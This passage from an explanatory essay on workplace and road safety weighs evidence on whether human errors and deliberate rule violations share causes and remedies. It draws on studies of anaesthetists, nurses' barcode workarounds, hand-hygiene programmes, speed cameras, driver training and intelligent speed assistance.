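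"Different origins" is a stronger conclusion than the model supports, because an indirect cause is still a cause. In *A test of direct and indirect pathways linking safety climate, psychological health* (Fogarty and Buikstra, 2008), a study of 308 maintenance engineers, safety climate accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in violations and 52 per cent of the variation in psychological health. Violations and psychological health together predicted 58 per cent of the variation in errors.

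From these figures we can work out roughly how closely climate and errors must be related. Climate's correlation with violations is √.63, or about .79 in size, and with psychological health √.52, or about .72. Suppose that climate affects errors only through these two, that they are otherwise unrelated to each other, and that more violations and poorer health both increase errors. The correlation between climate and errors then depends on how the 58 per cent is divided:

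- If only violations affected errors, it would be √.58 × .79, or about .60.
- If only psychological health did, it would be √.58 × .72, or about .55.
- If both did, it could be as high as about .65.

Climate would therefore account for between 30 and 43 per cent of the variation in errors, even though it has no direct effect on them in the model. If these relationships are causal, an organization that improved its climate could expect both fewer violations and fewer errors.

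The percentages are almost certainly too high, because workers reported the climate, their health, their violations and their errors in the same questionnaire, and an unhappy worker might have given gloomy answers to everything. Parker's model of speeding explained drivers' measured speeds far less well than the speeding they reported. A similar drop here would leave climate with a modest influence on violations and errors. A single survey also can't establish that violations came before errors, and violations sometimes come after errors, as with the engineer who forgot the oil.

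## What has been observed in hospitals?

Clinicians work under more rules than any of them could learn. *Breaking the rules* (2011) counts about 75 guidelines and policies that apply to one patient with a broken hip, and 21 organizations that publish guidelines related to anaesthesia. Some breaches must therefore be unintended, because clinicians can't deliberately break a guideline they don't know about. To study deliberate violations, researchers have mostly picked a few well-known rules and asked clinicians whether they would break them.

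### Why do anaesthetists break rules they know?

*Anaesthetists' intentions to violate safety guidelines* (Beatty and Beatty, 2004) applied the theory of planned behaviour to three violations: not visiting a patient before surgery, not checking the equipment before anaesthesia, and silencing alarms during it. Anaesthetists' intentions depended most on what they believed their colleagues and other important people would think. Their own sense of right and wrong came next, followed by their beliefs about the consequences, which would include harm to the patient. Perceived control had the least influence.

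Anaesthetists who thought a violation more serious were less likely to commit it, except when the violation was silencing alarms. Beatty and Beatty suspect that anaesthetists don't trust the alarms. Someone who has heard many false alarms may agree that alarms matter and still silence the next one, in which case the equipment is at least partly the cause.

In *Motivational influences on anaesthetists' use of practice guidelines* (2009), Phipps, Beatty and colleagues asked 629 anaesthetists about three scenarios and found almost the opposite ranking. *Determinants of intention to deviate from clinical practice guidelines* (2010), apparently based on the same survey, says the guidelines covered visiting patients before surgery, checking equipment and handling bags of intravenous fluid.

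| Belief | Rank in Beatty and Beatty | Scenarios in which it predicted violating, in Phipps and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What others would think | First | One of three |
| Whether it is right or wrong | Second | Not among the beliefs listed |
| What the consequences would be | Third | All three |
| How much control they have | Fourth | All three |
| What their peers do | Not among the beliefs listed | Two of three |

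The question about peers may explain part of the disagreement. An anaesthetist who sees colleagues skip the visit will probably assume that they would not object if he skipped it too. If a survey asks about both peers' behaviour and approval, the analysis may attribute to behaviour an effect that it would otherwise attribute to approval. The two surveys also covered somewhat different violations. Studies of drivers disagreed similarly about which belief matters most, so the ranking is a poor guide to what a hospital should try to change first.

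Whether clinicians would break a rule also depends heavily on the situation. In another survey, 192 Australian anaesthetists considered 11 planned operations in which going ahead would breach a standard or guideline. The share who would have gone ahead ranged from 8 to 90 per cent across the scenarios. A general attitude to rules can't explain that range if the same people answered every question.

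Practical obstacles explain some of the missed visits. Curran, Chmielewski and colleagues surveyed 415 anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland in 1985, and 22 per cent saw fewer than half of their patients before surgery. The reasons were often organizational. Many departments served several hospitals, and there was little sign that anyone had planned admissions or operating lists around the visits. Most departments also had no rigid policy on assessment, so many of these anaesthetists may not have been breaking a rule.

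People who know a guideline don't always follow it. Researchers interviewed 41 anaesthetists in South West England on a single day about checking their anaesthetic machines. About 80 per cent said they had recently read the latest guidelines, but only one had done a complete check, and 39 had left out at least one step. When nearly everyone omits something, a routine violation is the most likely explanation, although some may have forgotten a step.

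*Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008) describes observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists. Their violations depended on the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetist, both as an individual and as a member of a profession. This agrees with Reason's view that attitudes are only part of the explanation. The paper calls violations "distinct from human errors" but, like the study of North Sea oil workers, it did not examine the causes of errors.

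Attitudes and working conditions may not be separate causes. Kim and Jeong (2021), in *Perioperative patient safety management activities*, surveyed 330 operating-room nurses in 12 Korean hospitals. Nurses who rated their hospital's safety management system more highly also had more favourable attitudes to safety work, felt more social pressure to do it and felt more in control of it. If the link is causal, nurses' attitudes depend partly on how the hospital is run. But the same nurses rated both the system and themselves, so part of the link may come from how each nurse tends to answer surveys (common method variance).

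### Bar codes that won't scan

Many hospitals use bar codes to check medicines at the bedside. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software gives a warning if either doesn't match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff at five American hospitals got around this procedure. Between 2003 and 2006 they watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the system's records.

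The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient. One puts the steps in the wrong order, by recording a medicine as given before the patient has taken it. The other seven add something unauthorized. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs and carts, or wore several patients' codes on their sleeves, so that they could scan without going near the wristband.

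Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes, assigning 12 to the organization, 11 to the technology and the rest to the task, the patient or the surroundings. For example, some computer carts did not fit through the doors of patients' rooms, and some patients chewed or soaked their wristbands.

Whenever nurses give a medicine without a confirming scan, the system asks them for a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check on the medicine for 10.3 per cent of about 308,000 doses, and the check on the patient for 4.2 per cent of about 142,000 administrations. These are some of the reasons they gave, and an override can count under more than one:

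| Reason | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, no further explanation | 24,620 | 318 |
| No readable bar code on the medicine | 5,062 | |
| No readable wristband on the patient | | 3,631 |
| Equipment failure, such as a flat battery | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning did not fit the work, as with a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning slower or harder than other methods | 35 | 12 |

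We can't determine from the log how many medicine overrides were caused by the equipment. Nurses recorded 77 per cent of them as "would not scan", with no further explanation, and attributed only about one in 900 to scanning being slow or difficult. Taken at face value, these figures describe nurses who wanted to scan and couldn't. But the nurses chose the reasons themselves, and "would not scan" is easier to enter than "I was in a hurry".

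The log is also a poor measure of violations. The system permits an override when a bar code is unreadable, so many overrides broke no rule. A nurse who scans a wristband copy taped to a doorjamb may trigger no alert, and the log then records full compliance.

Some of the workarounds were unintended violations. Some nurses had not learned which of several bar codes to scan. Others, including agency nurses who moved between hospitals, didn't know the policy on double-checking high-risk medicines. These violations came from a lack of information, which is the usual explanation for errors.

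The same problems have persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new bar-code system. The label on the medicine was smudged, so the nurse copied the label from the ordering system and pasted it in. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, still lists missing or unusable bar codes, inflexible software, poor maintenance and distractions. In another 2025 study, *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorized the medicines, or worked from a printout. Some identified patients by bed number.

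A survey of 199 nurses at two American children's hospitals compared routine work with emergencies more systematically. Nurses rated how much they departed from protocol, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("a great deal"), at three steps: checking the patient's identity, matching the medicine to the record, and documenting the dose. They reported more violations in emergencies than in routine work, and more when checking identity than at the other two steps. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* also reports differences between units but not between the two hospitals. In routine work, nurses on the cancer and transplant units reported skipping identity checks more than nurses elsewhere, but the units did not differ on the other two steps.

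A general disregard for rules should have raised all three. Cancer patients often stay a long time, so perhaps their nurses recognized them and saw little point in reading a wristband. The difference between emergencies and routine work is also hard to attribute to personality, because each nurse rated both. But violations in emergencies are easier to excuse, so nurses may also have been more willing to admit them.

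Research on workarounds has a built-in bias towards situational causes. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the field, explains that when it was hard to tell whether a behaviour was a workaround, the reviewers looked at its suggested cause. For example, they counted skipping the wristband check as a workaround where the time the check took was a suggested barrier. Researchers who use time pressure to identify workarounds will naturally find that workarounds come from time pressure.

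### How compliance with a new rule faded

Conditions can explain why people break a rule on a particular day, but not why breaking it becomes routine. Rasmussen, whose three levels of performance Reason adopted, argued that workers take whichever path is most useful and productive rather than following strict procedures. Later work extended his idea to medicine as the Rasmussen/Amalberti model.

In this model, a new safety rule limits what people may do, which slows the work. The managers who imposed the rule then ask for more output. Staff start taking shortcuts, which gets more done and benefits them personally, for instance by letting them finish earlier. Nothing bad happens, because a well-designed system has wide safety margins. Supervisors therefore tolerate or even encourage the shortcuts, which become the normal way of working. After that, practice may stay where it is, return towards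 the rule, or move further from it until somebody is harmed.

In 2004 the chief anaesthetist at the Percy military hospital in France introduced a rule that whoever visited a patient on the day before surgery must write down the planned drugs and the method of keeping the airway open, because a different anaesthetist might be on duty the next day and would need the plan. All the staff signed the protocol. Two anaesthetists then checked the records of 717 patients without telling their colleagues, and nobody gave reminders or feedback.

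Before the rule, anaesthetists recorded 62 per cent of the required items on average. This rose to 78 per cent in the first two weeks after the rule and was about the same at six months, but by twelve months it had fallen almost to its original level.

Compliance was better for the first operation of the day, usually the most complex, and worse for unscheduled surgery. By the end of the year it was also worse for Monday operations. A single anaesthetist had to visit all the Monday patients on Sunday while also handling every emergency.

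When the investigators revealed the study, the anaesthetists mostly blamed competing duties or said that the rule made little sense on Sundays and in emergencies. One had never seen the point of the rule and had carried on as before. Another doctor objected to following a colleague's plan because he had to make his own judgements, and a nurse complained that the rule would turn nurses from advisers into "syringe shooters". These last two objections concern professional standing and are closer to the traditional explanation of violations.

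The investigators concluded that their results confirmed the model. Compliance did fade, but several details fit the model badly. It predicts that erosion starts soon after a rule is introduced, but the decline was not significant at six months. It also predicts that the drift spreads to everyone, but one of the four anaesthetists whose records they compared continued to comply very well. The investigators suspected that a senior colleague had set a bad example, which is possible, but with so few doctors they could not establish who influenced whom. No recorded adverse event was related to the rule, so the study shows that practice departed from a written rule, but not that it became more dangerous.

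Treating every blank entry as a violation is also a problem, because an anaesthetist who forgot to write the plan leaves the same record as one who decided not to. Both should become more common on a busy Sunday. The interviews suggest that many omissions were deliberate. The doctors had their records in front of them, but a blank entry doesn't show why it is blank, and someone who forgot may well offer a reason afterwards.

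### What produces unintended medication errors?

The evidence on unintended errors also concerns working conditions, though much of it is less direct. Interruptions are an obvious possible cause, because slips and lapses are failures of attention and memory, and interruptions strain both. Researchers studying distractions during anaesthesia judged that 92 of the events they recorded, or 22 per cent, had a negative effect and 14 had a positive one. Of 298 nurses surveyed in Addis Ababa for *Medication administration errors and contributing factors among nurses*, 54 per cent had faced interruptions while giving medicines and 62 per cent had no training in giving them safely. These conditions are clearly widespread, but these figures don't show how many errors they cause.

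Koppel and colleagues' study of bar codes describes both look-alike medicines and missing information. A nurse may believe she has four 50 mg tablets when one or two of the packages contain a different dose, or a different drug with tablets of similar size and shape. Scanning every package would catch the mix-up, but some nurses scanned one package four times to save effort, so the error could reach the patient undetected.

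The information was missing because the software could not fit all the instructions for a medicine on one screen. An icon led to the rest, but it looked the same whether or not there were more instructions, and it did not change when somebody added an update, so a nurse could easily miss one. Having to click through several screens was also one cause of workarounds. The same poorly designed display could therefore lead one nurse to make an error and another to commit a violation.

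Lack of skill also has some support as an explanation. Among 372 errors and near misses reported at three Canadian children's centres, insufficient training, overtime and supervising a student were all associated with more severe outcomes. This finding doesn't show whether these factors made errors more likely. In a survey of 375 nurses at three Canadian children's hospitals, those who had worked longer on a ward reported more errors, which is harder to reconcile with the skill explanation. They may have had patients who were harder to care for, been better at noticing their errors, or been less afraid to report them.

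Error reports have a further weakness, because staff decide what counts as an error. In one study from the review of nurses' workarounds, nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining them as something else. Direct observation doesn't have this problem. Westbrook (2024), in *Medication administration errors in children*, used trained observers to record how 298 nurses gave medicines at a children's hospital in Sydney. She recommends concentrating on intravenous medicines and on nurses' work environment, including better-designed medication technology. Koppel and colleagues made very similar recommendations for workarounds.

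### Does workload raise both?

The evidence that workload increases violations is fairly good. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, by van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, linked workarounds in four Dutch hospitals to the number of patients per nurse, the time of the medication round and the day of the week. Workarounds were also associated with types of medicine that nurses seldom gave and with medicines not taken by mouth. The latter include intravenous medicines, where Westbrook would concentrate on preventing errors. Intravenous medicines take more steps to prepare, so nurses have more steps to get wrong or skip.

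The pressure can be much greater elsewhere. *An exploration of workarounds and their perceived impact on antibiotic stewardship* describes hospital wards in Malawi where two nurses typically care for 60 patients. The nurses couldn't get to every bed, so they left filled syringes with patients' relatives until somebody could give the injection. One nurse would also sign for a dose that another gave. The nurses blamed understaffing and tiredness, and with 30 patients each, a better attitude probably wouldn't have helped.

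The evidence linking workload to errors comes more from related conditions, such as overtime and interruptions, than from direct measurements of workload. In the maintenance survey, time pressure was the factor most closely related to both shortcuts and memory lapses. Together with that survey and the fatigue studies of truck drivers, the hospital evidence makes it likely that errors and violations share a cause. A better test would have observers follow medication rounds, record the number of patients per nurse, and count both workarounds and errors on each round.

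If workload does raise both, the harm could grow faster than either. Suppose that nurses pick up the wrong medicine for 100 doses in every 10,000, that a scan catches nine out of ten of these errors, and that nurses skip the scan for 10 per cent of doses. Of the 100 wrong medicines, nurses scan 90 and miss 9 of them, while the 10 they don't scan all reach patients. That makes 19. Now let a heavier workload double both rates:

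| | Wrong medicines picked up | Scans skipped | Wrong medicines reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 100 | 10% | 19 |
| Only skipped scans double | 100 | 20% | 28 |
| Only picking errors double | 200 | 10% | 38 |
| Both double | 200 | 20% | 56 |

With these invented figures, doubling both almost triples the number of wrong medicines that reach patients. The calculation assumes that nurses who have picked up the wrong medicine are no more likely than usual to skip the scan. If hurrying leads nurses to do both at once, the total would be higher.

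## Do errors and violations respond to different remedies?

A strict test of the usual advice about remedies needs four comparisons. If the advice is right, they should come out like this:

| Remedy | Expected effect on errors | Expected effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or information | Fewer | Little change |
| Attitudes, norms or enforcement | Little change | Fewer |

No study appears to have made all four. A few researchers have trained drivers' skills and then compared both crashes and violations, which roughly covers the first row. Studies of persuasion and enforcement mostly measure only violations, so hardly any evidence shows whether these remedies also reduce errors.

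The predictions that a remedy will have little effect are the hardest to test. A small study will often find no significant effect even when a remedy works, so a null result supports such a prediction only if the study could have detected a worthwhile effect.

A remedy's apparent effect also depends on whether researchers measure what people believe, what they say they do, or what a camera or observer records them doing. In Parker's study, drivers' beliefs predicted the speeding they reported far better than they predicted their measured speeds, so a campaign may change beliefs much more than it changes driving.

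### Persuading drivers to slow down

In *Modifying beliefs and attitudes to exceeding the speed limit*, Parker, Stradling and Manstead (1996) tested four short videos. Three used the main parts of the theory of planned behaviour, and the fourth used anticipated regret, which is how bad drivers expect to feel after speeding. Two of the four changed drivers' beliefs significantly, and general attitudes to speeding changed too. These results don't show whether the drivers sped less.

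Scotland tried a similar approach on television, with three 40-second advertisements shown between 1999 and 2001, one each for attitudes, social pressure and perceived control (Stead, Tagg and colleagues, *Fools speed*). In *Development and evaluation of a mass media Theory of Planned Behaviour intervention*, Stead, Tagg and colleagues (2005) followed a group of drivers over the campaign and found significant changes in their attitudes and feelings about speeding. But other events in those years could also have changed attitudes, and the survey relied on drivers' own reports of their speed.

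Two randomized trials also found changes in reported behaviour. Elliott and Armitage (2009), in *Promoting drivers' compliance with speed limits*, assigned 300 drivers to receive persuasive messages or to a control group. A month later, the messages had changed one belief about what makes it easy or hard to keep to the limit. Drivers who received them also felt more in control of their speed and reported complying more. The statistical analysis suggested that the change in belief made drivers feel more in control, which in turn increased their reported compliance.

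This agrees with Elliott's earlier survey, in which perceived control mattered far more than attitude. It also fits the traditional account poorly, because the messages seem to have worked by convincing drivers that they were able to keep to the limit rather than that speeding was wrong.

The other trial tested if-then plans. In *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce drivers' speeding behavior* (2015), 117 drivers filled in a sheet linking situations that tempted them to speed with ways to resist. A driver might decide that if the car behind gets too close, he will let it pass. Another 126 received general information about the risks of speeding instead. A month later, the drivers who had made plans reported speeding significantly less often than the others.

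However, the plans worked only for drivers who had been speeding more than they intended to. The plans did not change anyone's intentions, and the researchers concluded that they weakened the effect of habit. A driver who means to keep to the limit but speeds out of habit is close to making a slip, because he isn't doing what he intended. So the plans worked on the speeding that most resembles an error, and there is no sign that they helped drivers who were content to speed.

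Neither trial measured speed. Drivers who have read a message against speeding, or written a plan to stop, may be more reluctant to admit to speeding a month later. Self-reports can make almost any programme look successful. *Research into the National Speed Awareness Course* evaluated a British course for drivers caught speeding, and 99 per cent of those who responded at follow-up said they had changed their driving.

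It may take large changes in several beliefs to change behaviour much. *Testing the capacity within an extended theory of planned behaviour to reduce* (2011) used questionnaires from 198 young drivers to simulate how changing their beliefs would affect 11 kinds of violation. Changing every belief as far as the scales allowed reduced simulated violations by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, but intentions changed more than behaviour. Meaningful reductions in violations required changing several beliefs at once, whereas Elliott and Armitage's messages changed one. The simulation also assumes that the beliefs cause the behaviour, so even its more modest results may be optimistic.

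### Cameras and hospital hand-washing

The evidence for enforcement is better, because researchers have measured speed directly. Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* reviewed 35 studies. Compared with control areas, cameras cut average speeds by 1 to 15 per cent and the proportion of vehicles speeding by 14 to 65 per cent. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent.

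The reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best and found them too different to combine into one estimate. An earlier review, Pilkington and Kinra's *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties*, found only 14 studies, all observational. Authorities also tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places would have had fewer crashes the next year without them. This affects the crash figures more than the speed figures. Cameras almost certainly reduce speeding, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

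We cannot tell from the fall in crashes whether cameras also reduce errors. A driver who notices a pedestrian late has more time to stop at a lower speed, so cameras could prevent many crashes that involve errors without making anyone more attentive. To find out whether drivers make fewer errors, researchers would have to count missed signs or late braking before and after a camera goes up.

Direct observation in hospitals provides similar evidence. A World Health Organization review found that staff cleaned their hands, on average, 38.7 per cent of the times they should have. Since 2005 the organization has promoted a programme with five parts: supplies such as alcohol hand rub where staff need them, training, observation with feedback, reminders, and a climate in which the whole hospital prioritizes clean hands.

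Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital*, reviewed 41 studies and pooled those that observed staff directly and were similar enough to combine. Their estimates appear below as odds ratios, with my conversion into compliance rates for a hospital that starts at 38.7 per cent:

| Programme | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Compliance |
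|---|---|---|
| Supplies alone or education alone | 4.30 (0.43 to 46.57) | 73% (21% to 97%) |
| All five parts | 6.51 (1.58 to 31.91) | 80% (50% to 95%) |
| All five, plus goals, rewards or accountability | 11.83 (2.67 to 53.79) | 88% (63% to 97%) |

The intervals are so wide that the ranking is uncertain, but the full programme very probably works. In two randomized trials, adding goals to it also helped (pooled odds ratio 1.35). One trial covered 67 wards in three Dutch hospitals. Compliance there rose from 23 to 42 per cent with the standard programme and from 20 to 53 per cent when wards also set goals, and both groups kept their gains for at least six months.

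None of this shows which remedy works on which kind of failure. A nurse who doesn't clean her hands may have forgotten or may have decided not to bother, and the observer records both cases the same way. The programme includes remedies for both. The analysis also puts supplies and education in one category, although supplies make compliance easier and education provides information.

One hospital's approach could help separate errors from violations. *Effectiveness and Limitations of Hand Hygiene Promotion on Decreasing Healthcare–Associated Infections* describes a programme with lectures, reminders, hand-rub dispensers between beds and a $160 reward for departments that did well. From 2007 the hospital also fined staff $3, but only if they did not improve after someone spoke to them in person. Staff who had forgotten would often improve after the conversation, so the fine would fall mainly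 on those who had decided not to comply, without the hospital having to judge anyone's intent the first time.

Pada, Chee and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Ward level target accountability strategy for hand hygiene*, describe a similar sequence for whole wards. Each ward's target was its average over the previous six months plus 10 per cent. The hospital rewarded the wards that improved most, and its response to wards that missed their targets became firmer after one, two and three months.

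### Training drivers to spot hazards

The best-studied remedy for drivers' errors is hazard perception training, which teaches drivers to anticipate danger. Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Further down the road*, tested an online course of six half-hour sessions held at least a week apart. In one exercise, drivers watched a video that cut out just before something went wrong, predicted what would happen, and then saw the outcome.

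Young drivers randomly assigned to the course scored substantially higher on a hazard test than an untrained group, both about nine days and about ten weeks later. Their scores did not fall significantly between the two tests, whereas the effects of some earlier courses had faded after a week. But higher test scores don't necessarily mean fewer errors on the road. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, describes a review in which every study found that training improved young drivers' hazard perception but none measured crashes.

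Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, measured both crashes and violations. At six California licensing offices, they recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test. Each office alternated weekly between giving new drivers the full computer course and giving them only its initial test. The researchers then used state records to follow both groups for a year.

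Trained drivers identified an average of 2.0 of nine hazards before the course and 6.8 afterwards. But the test used the same nine scenes as the training, and drivers' scores were unrelated to their later crashes.

The training had no significant effect on crashes overall and no detectable effect on violations. Its effect on crashes differed significantly between men and women. Trained men had 23.7 per cent fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had 10.7 per cent more than untrained women, though the difference among women could easily be chance. Trained men had lower crash rates than untrained men at 17 and 18, but a higher rate at 16 (0.096 crashes per driver, compared with 0.080).

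The traditional account predicts the lack of effect on violations. But it also predicts fewer errors, and a crash rate that hardly changed is weak evidence of that. The researchers had only each driver's total number of violations, so a fall in one kind could have gone unnoticed.

The study was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The two groups averaged about 0.09 crashes per driver, or roughly 235 crashes each. If crashes are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two crash rates is about

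√(1/235 + 1/235) = .092

The 95 per cent interval around a finding of no difference would therefore run from about 17 per cent fewer crashes to 20 per cent more. The study would usually have missed a true reduction of 10 per cent.

A larger trial began in July 2024. According to Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, the plan is to enrol 8,000 drivers and compare training in hazard perception or attention with other courses. If these drivers crash as often as the Californians did, the trial will reliably detect only reductions in crashes of about 20 per cent or more.

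*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) compared errors and violations among 2,372 Dutch drivers who had learned partly in simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had received about four hours of hazard training, while the others had used simulators that did not offer it. The trained drivers looked around better in a simulated junction test, needed fewer hours of lessons on the road and were more likely to pass their driving test at the first attempt. Once they were driving alone, however, they reported about as many errors, violations and accidents as the others.

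Violations again stayed the same, but so did the errors that the training was supposed to reduce. The study was not a randomized trial and used an unvalidated questionnaire. However, Kuipers works for the company that developed the training, so any bias would probably have favoured the training, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

Training that targets attention has produced more encouraging results. One trial randomly assigned 152 teenage drivers with ADHD either to practise limiting how long they looked away from the road or to take an ordinary course. Devices in the teenagers' own cars recorded sudden changes in momentum and glances away from the road of two seconds or more, according to HCPLive. PsyPost reports that during these changes in momentum, the trained group had fewer long glances and lower rates of collisions and near-collisions. The recorded glances measure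 inattention more directly than crashes do, but a driver who chooses to read a text message will also look away for more than two seconds.

*Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?* describes a study of ten training sessions for older drivers, held over five weeks. State records showed significantly fewer at-fault crashes among people who had practised reasoning or processing visual information quickly. Memory training had no such effect. These results support the idea that improving mental skills can prevent crashes, but they don't show whether violations changed.

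### How skill training affects risk-taking

On the traditional account, skill training should not change how much risk people take. McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006), in *Does anticipation training affect drivers' risk taking?*, pointed out that training could also increase or decrease risk-taking. In their first experiment, novice drivers took fewer risks in video-based simulations after hazard perception training. Their second experiment suggested that this was because the training improved hazard perception, not because it made drivers more cautious in general. A third experiment, which compared police drivers with and without advanced training, had similar results.

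A driver may go too fast simply because she sees no reason to slow down. If she learns to notice a parked van that could hide a child, she may choose to slow down without changing her general attitude to risk. In that case, a lack of skill contributes to the violation as well as to errors. But these experiments measured risk-taking in a laboratory, and the Californian study found no change in recorded violations.

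Other kinds of training may increase risk-taking. One example is skid training, which teaches drivers to regain control of a sliding car. The resolution in *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) opposes this kind of emergency training for learners and new drivers, on the grounds that the skills fade quickly and that drivers become overconfident and take more risks.

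Horswill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many driver training programmes were associated with more crashes. They treat overconfidence as a proposed explanation, not an established one, and their own course did not make drivers more confident. Training could plausibly have opposite effects depending on whether it makes dangers more visible or makes them seem easier to handle. If so, an organization should measure violations even when the training is meant to reduce only errors.

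Ordinary driver education has small effects at best. Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* covers 24 randomized trials of education for people who already had a licence. Most of the courses were for drivers with poor records. The pooled results were:

| Outcome | Number of trials | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
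| Traffic offences | 19 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Crashes | 15 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.41 |

The only significant effect was a 4 per cent fall in offences, which are mostly violations. If these courses taught mainly skill and information, this is the opposite of what we would expect from the traditional account. But courses for repeat offenders often try to change attitudes too, and the reviewers thought the fall might come from biases in the trials. The effects on offences and crashes are also too similar to show that education reduces one more than the other.

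Driver education in schools may even increase crashes. Roberts (2001) found that it leads teenagers to get their licences earlier, and found no evidence that it reduces crashes. In one trial, 27.5 per cent of students who took the course later crashed, compared with 26.7 per cent of those who did not. In a smaller trial, the figures were 16 and 14.5 per cent, and neither trial's difference was statistically significant. Even if the lessons improve teenagers' skills a little, getting a licence earlier gives them more time on the road at the most dangerous age.

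*Learning to Drive Safely* describes a more favourable review, which suggested that conventional driver education might reduce new drivers' crash rates by up to 5 per cent in the first 6 to 12 months. At the Californian crash rate, a trial would need more than 60,000 drivers in each group to detect a 5 per cent reduction reliably. So we can rule out large benefits from conventional driver education, but not small ones.

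### Remedies that work on both

Some remedies work against both errors and violations. A hand-rub dispenser beside the bed reminds a nurse who might forget and saves time for one who might not bother. An alcohol interlock, which prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, stops both a driver who knows he is drunk and one who wrongly believes he has sobered up. Rewriting a rule that does not fit the work can remove both the temptation to break it and a source of confusion.

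Intelligent speed assistance is the best-studied example in driving. The system identifies the local speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or stops the car from going faster. It should help a driver who missed the sign as well as one who ignored it.

ISA-UK's *Overall Field Trial Results* (2007) describes how British researchers tested the second version in four successive trials with a fleet of 20 cars. Each driver used a car daily for one month without the system, four months with it, and a final month without it. *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability* (Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites a trial of this design in which the system reduced speeds. It also cites an estimate that requiring speed assistance could reduce serious road injuries by up to 30 per cent, depending on how strictly drivers have to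 follow it.

The evidence for the main remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Main target | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four videos | Violations | Two changed beliefs | Weak, since behaviour is unknown |
| Scottish television campaign | Violations | Attitudes and feelings changed | Weak, with no measured speeds |
| Persuasive messages | Violations | Drivers reported more compliance | Moderate: randomized but self-reported |
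| If-then plans | Violations | Drivers who already wanted to stop reported less speeding | Moderate: randomized but self-reported |
| Speed cameras | Violations | 14% to 65% fewer vehicles speeding | Strong that speeding falls, weak on how much |
| Hand-hygiene programme | Both | Odds of compliance about 6.5 times as high | Fairly strong that it works, weak on how much |
| Hazard perception training | Errors | Better test scores, no clear overall effect on crashes or violations | Strong for test scores, weak for crashes |
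| Attention training for teenagers with ADHD | Errors | Fewer long glances, collisions and near-collisions | Moderate: randomized, but only 152 drivers |
| Education for licensed drivers | Both | Offences 4% lower, no clear effect on crashes | Fairly strong that any benefit is small |
| Emergency-control training | Errors | Possibly more risk-taking | Weak |
| Speed assistance with an override | Both | Lower speeds | Moderate, from small field trials |

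Cameras, hand-hygiene programmes and speed assistance are the remedies with the clearest effects on recorded behaviour. Cameras make speeding more likely to be punished, speed assistance makes it harder, and hand-hygiene programmes make compliance easier and try to change norms. The trials of persuasion show effects only on what people believe or report. None of those trials recorded speeds, so persuasion may still change behaviour.

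### Why an override brings attitudes back

Many speed-assistance systems let the driver override them, for example by pressing hard on the accelerator. European Union rules that began to take effect in 2022 require new vehicles to have a version that the driver can override. The override is meant for emergencies, but a driver can also use it because he is late.

Suppose a driver exceeds the speed limit for 100 km each month, 40 km because he missed a sign or lost track of his speed and 60 km on purpose. An accurate speed-limiting system that he can override would prevent all 40 km of unintended speeding, because he has no reason to override it when he wants to comply. If he overrides it for half of the other 60 km, 30 km of deliberate speeding will remain. In this invented example, the system prevents all of the errors but only half of the violations, so the remaining speeding depends on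 the driver's motives.

In the trial that Rowe and colleagues cite, drivers overrode the system on 16 per cent of the distance they drove on 70 mph roads, 13 per cent on 20 mph roads and 7 to 8 per cent on roads with limits in between. Young drivers and men overrode it most often, and they also report the most violations, so the system gives the least protection to the groups that most need it.

Rowe and colleagues surveyed 121 British drivers about whether they would override such a system to exceed the limit. A driver's attitude to overriding was the strongest predictor of intention, with a standardized weight of .67 (95 per cent interval .54 to .80). Social pressure had a weight of .16, and perceived control was not a significant predictor. Together, the three explained 61 per cent of the variation in intentions.

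The attitudes came from two separate sets of beliefs. Some drivers thought overriding would help them drive faster, overtake and arrive sooner. Others thought it would help them avoid crashes or respond to emergencies. Both sets predicted attitudes about equally well, with weights of .39 and .41, so a campaign that told drivers only how little time speeding saves would not address the beliefs about safety. Breaking the limit very rarely prevents a crash, so drivers who plan to override for safety are often making a mistake as well as planning a violation, and better information might help them.

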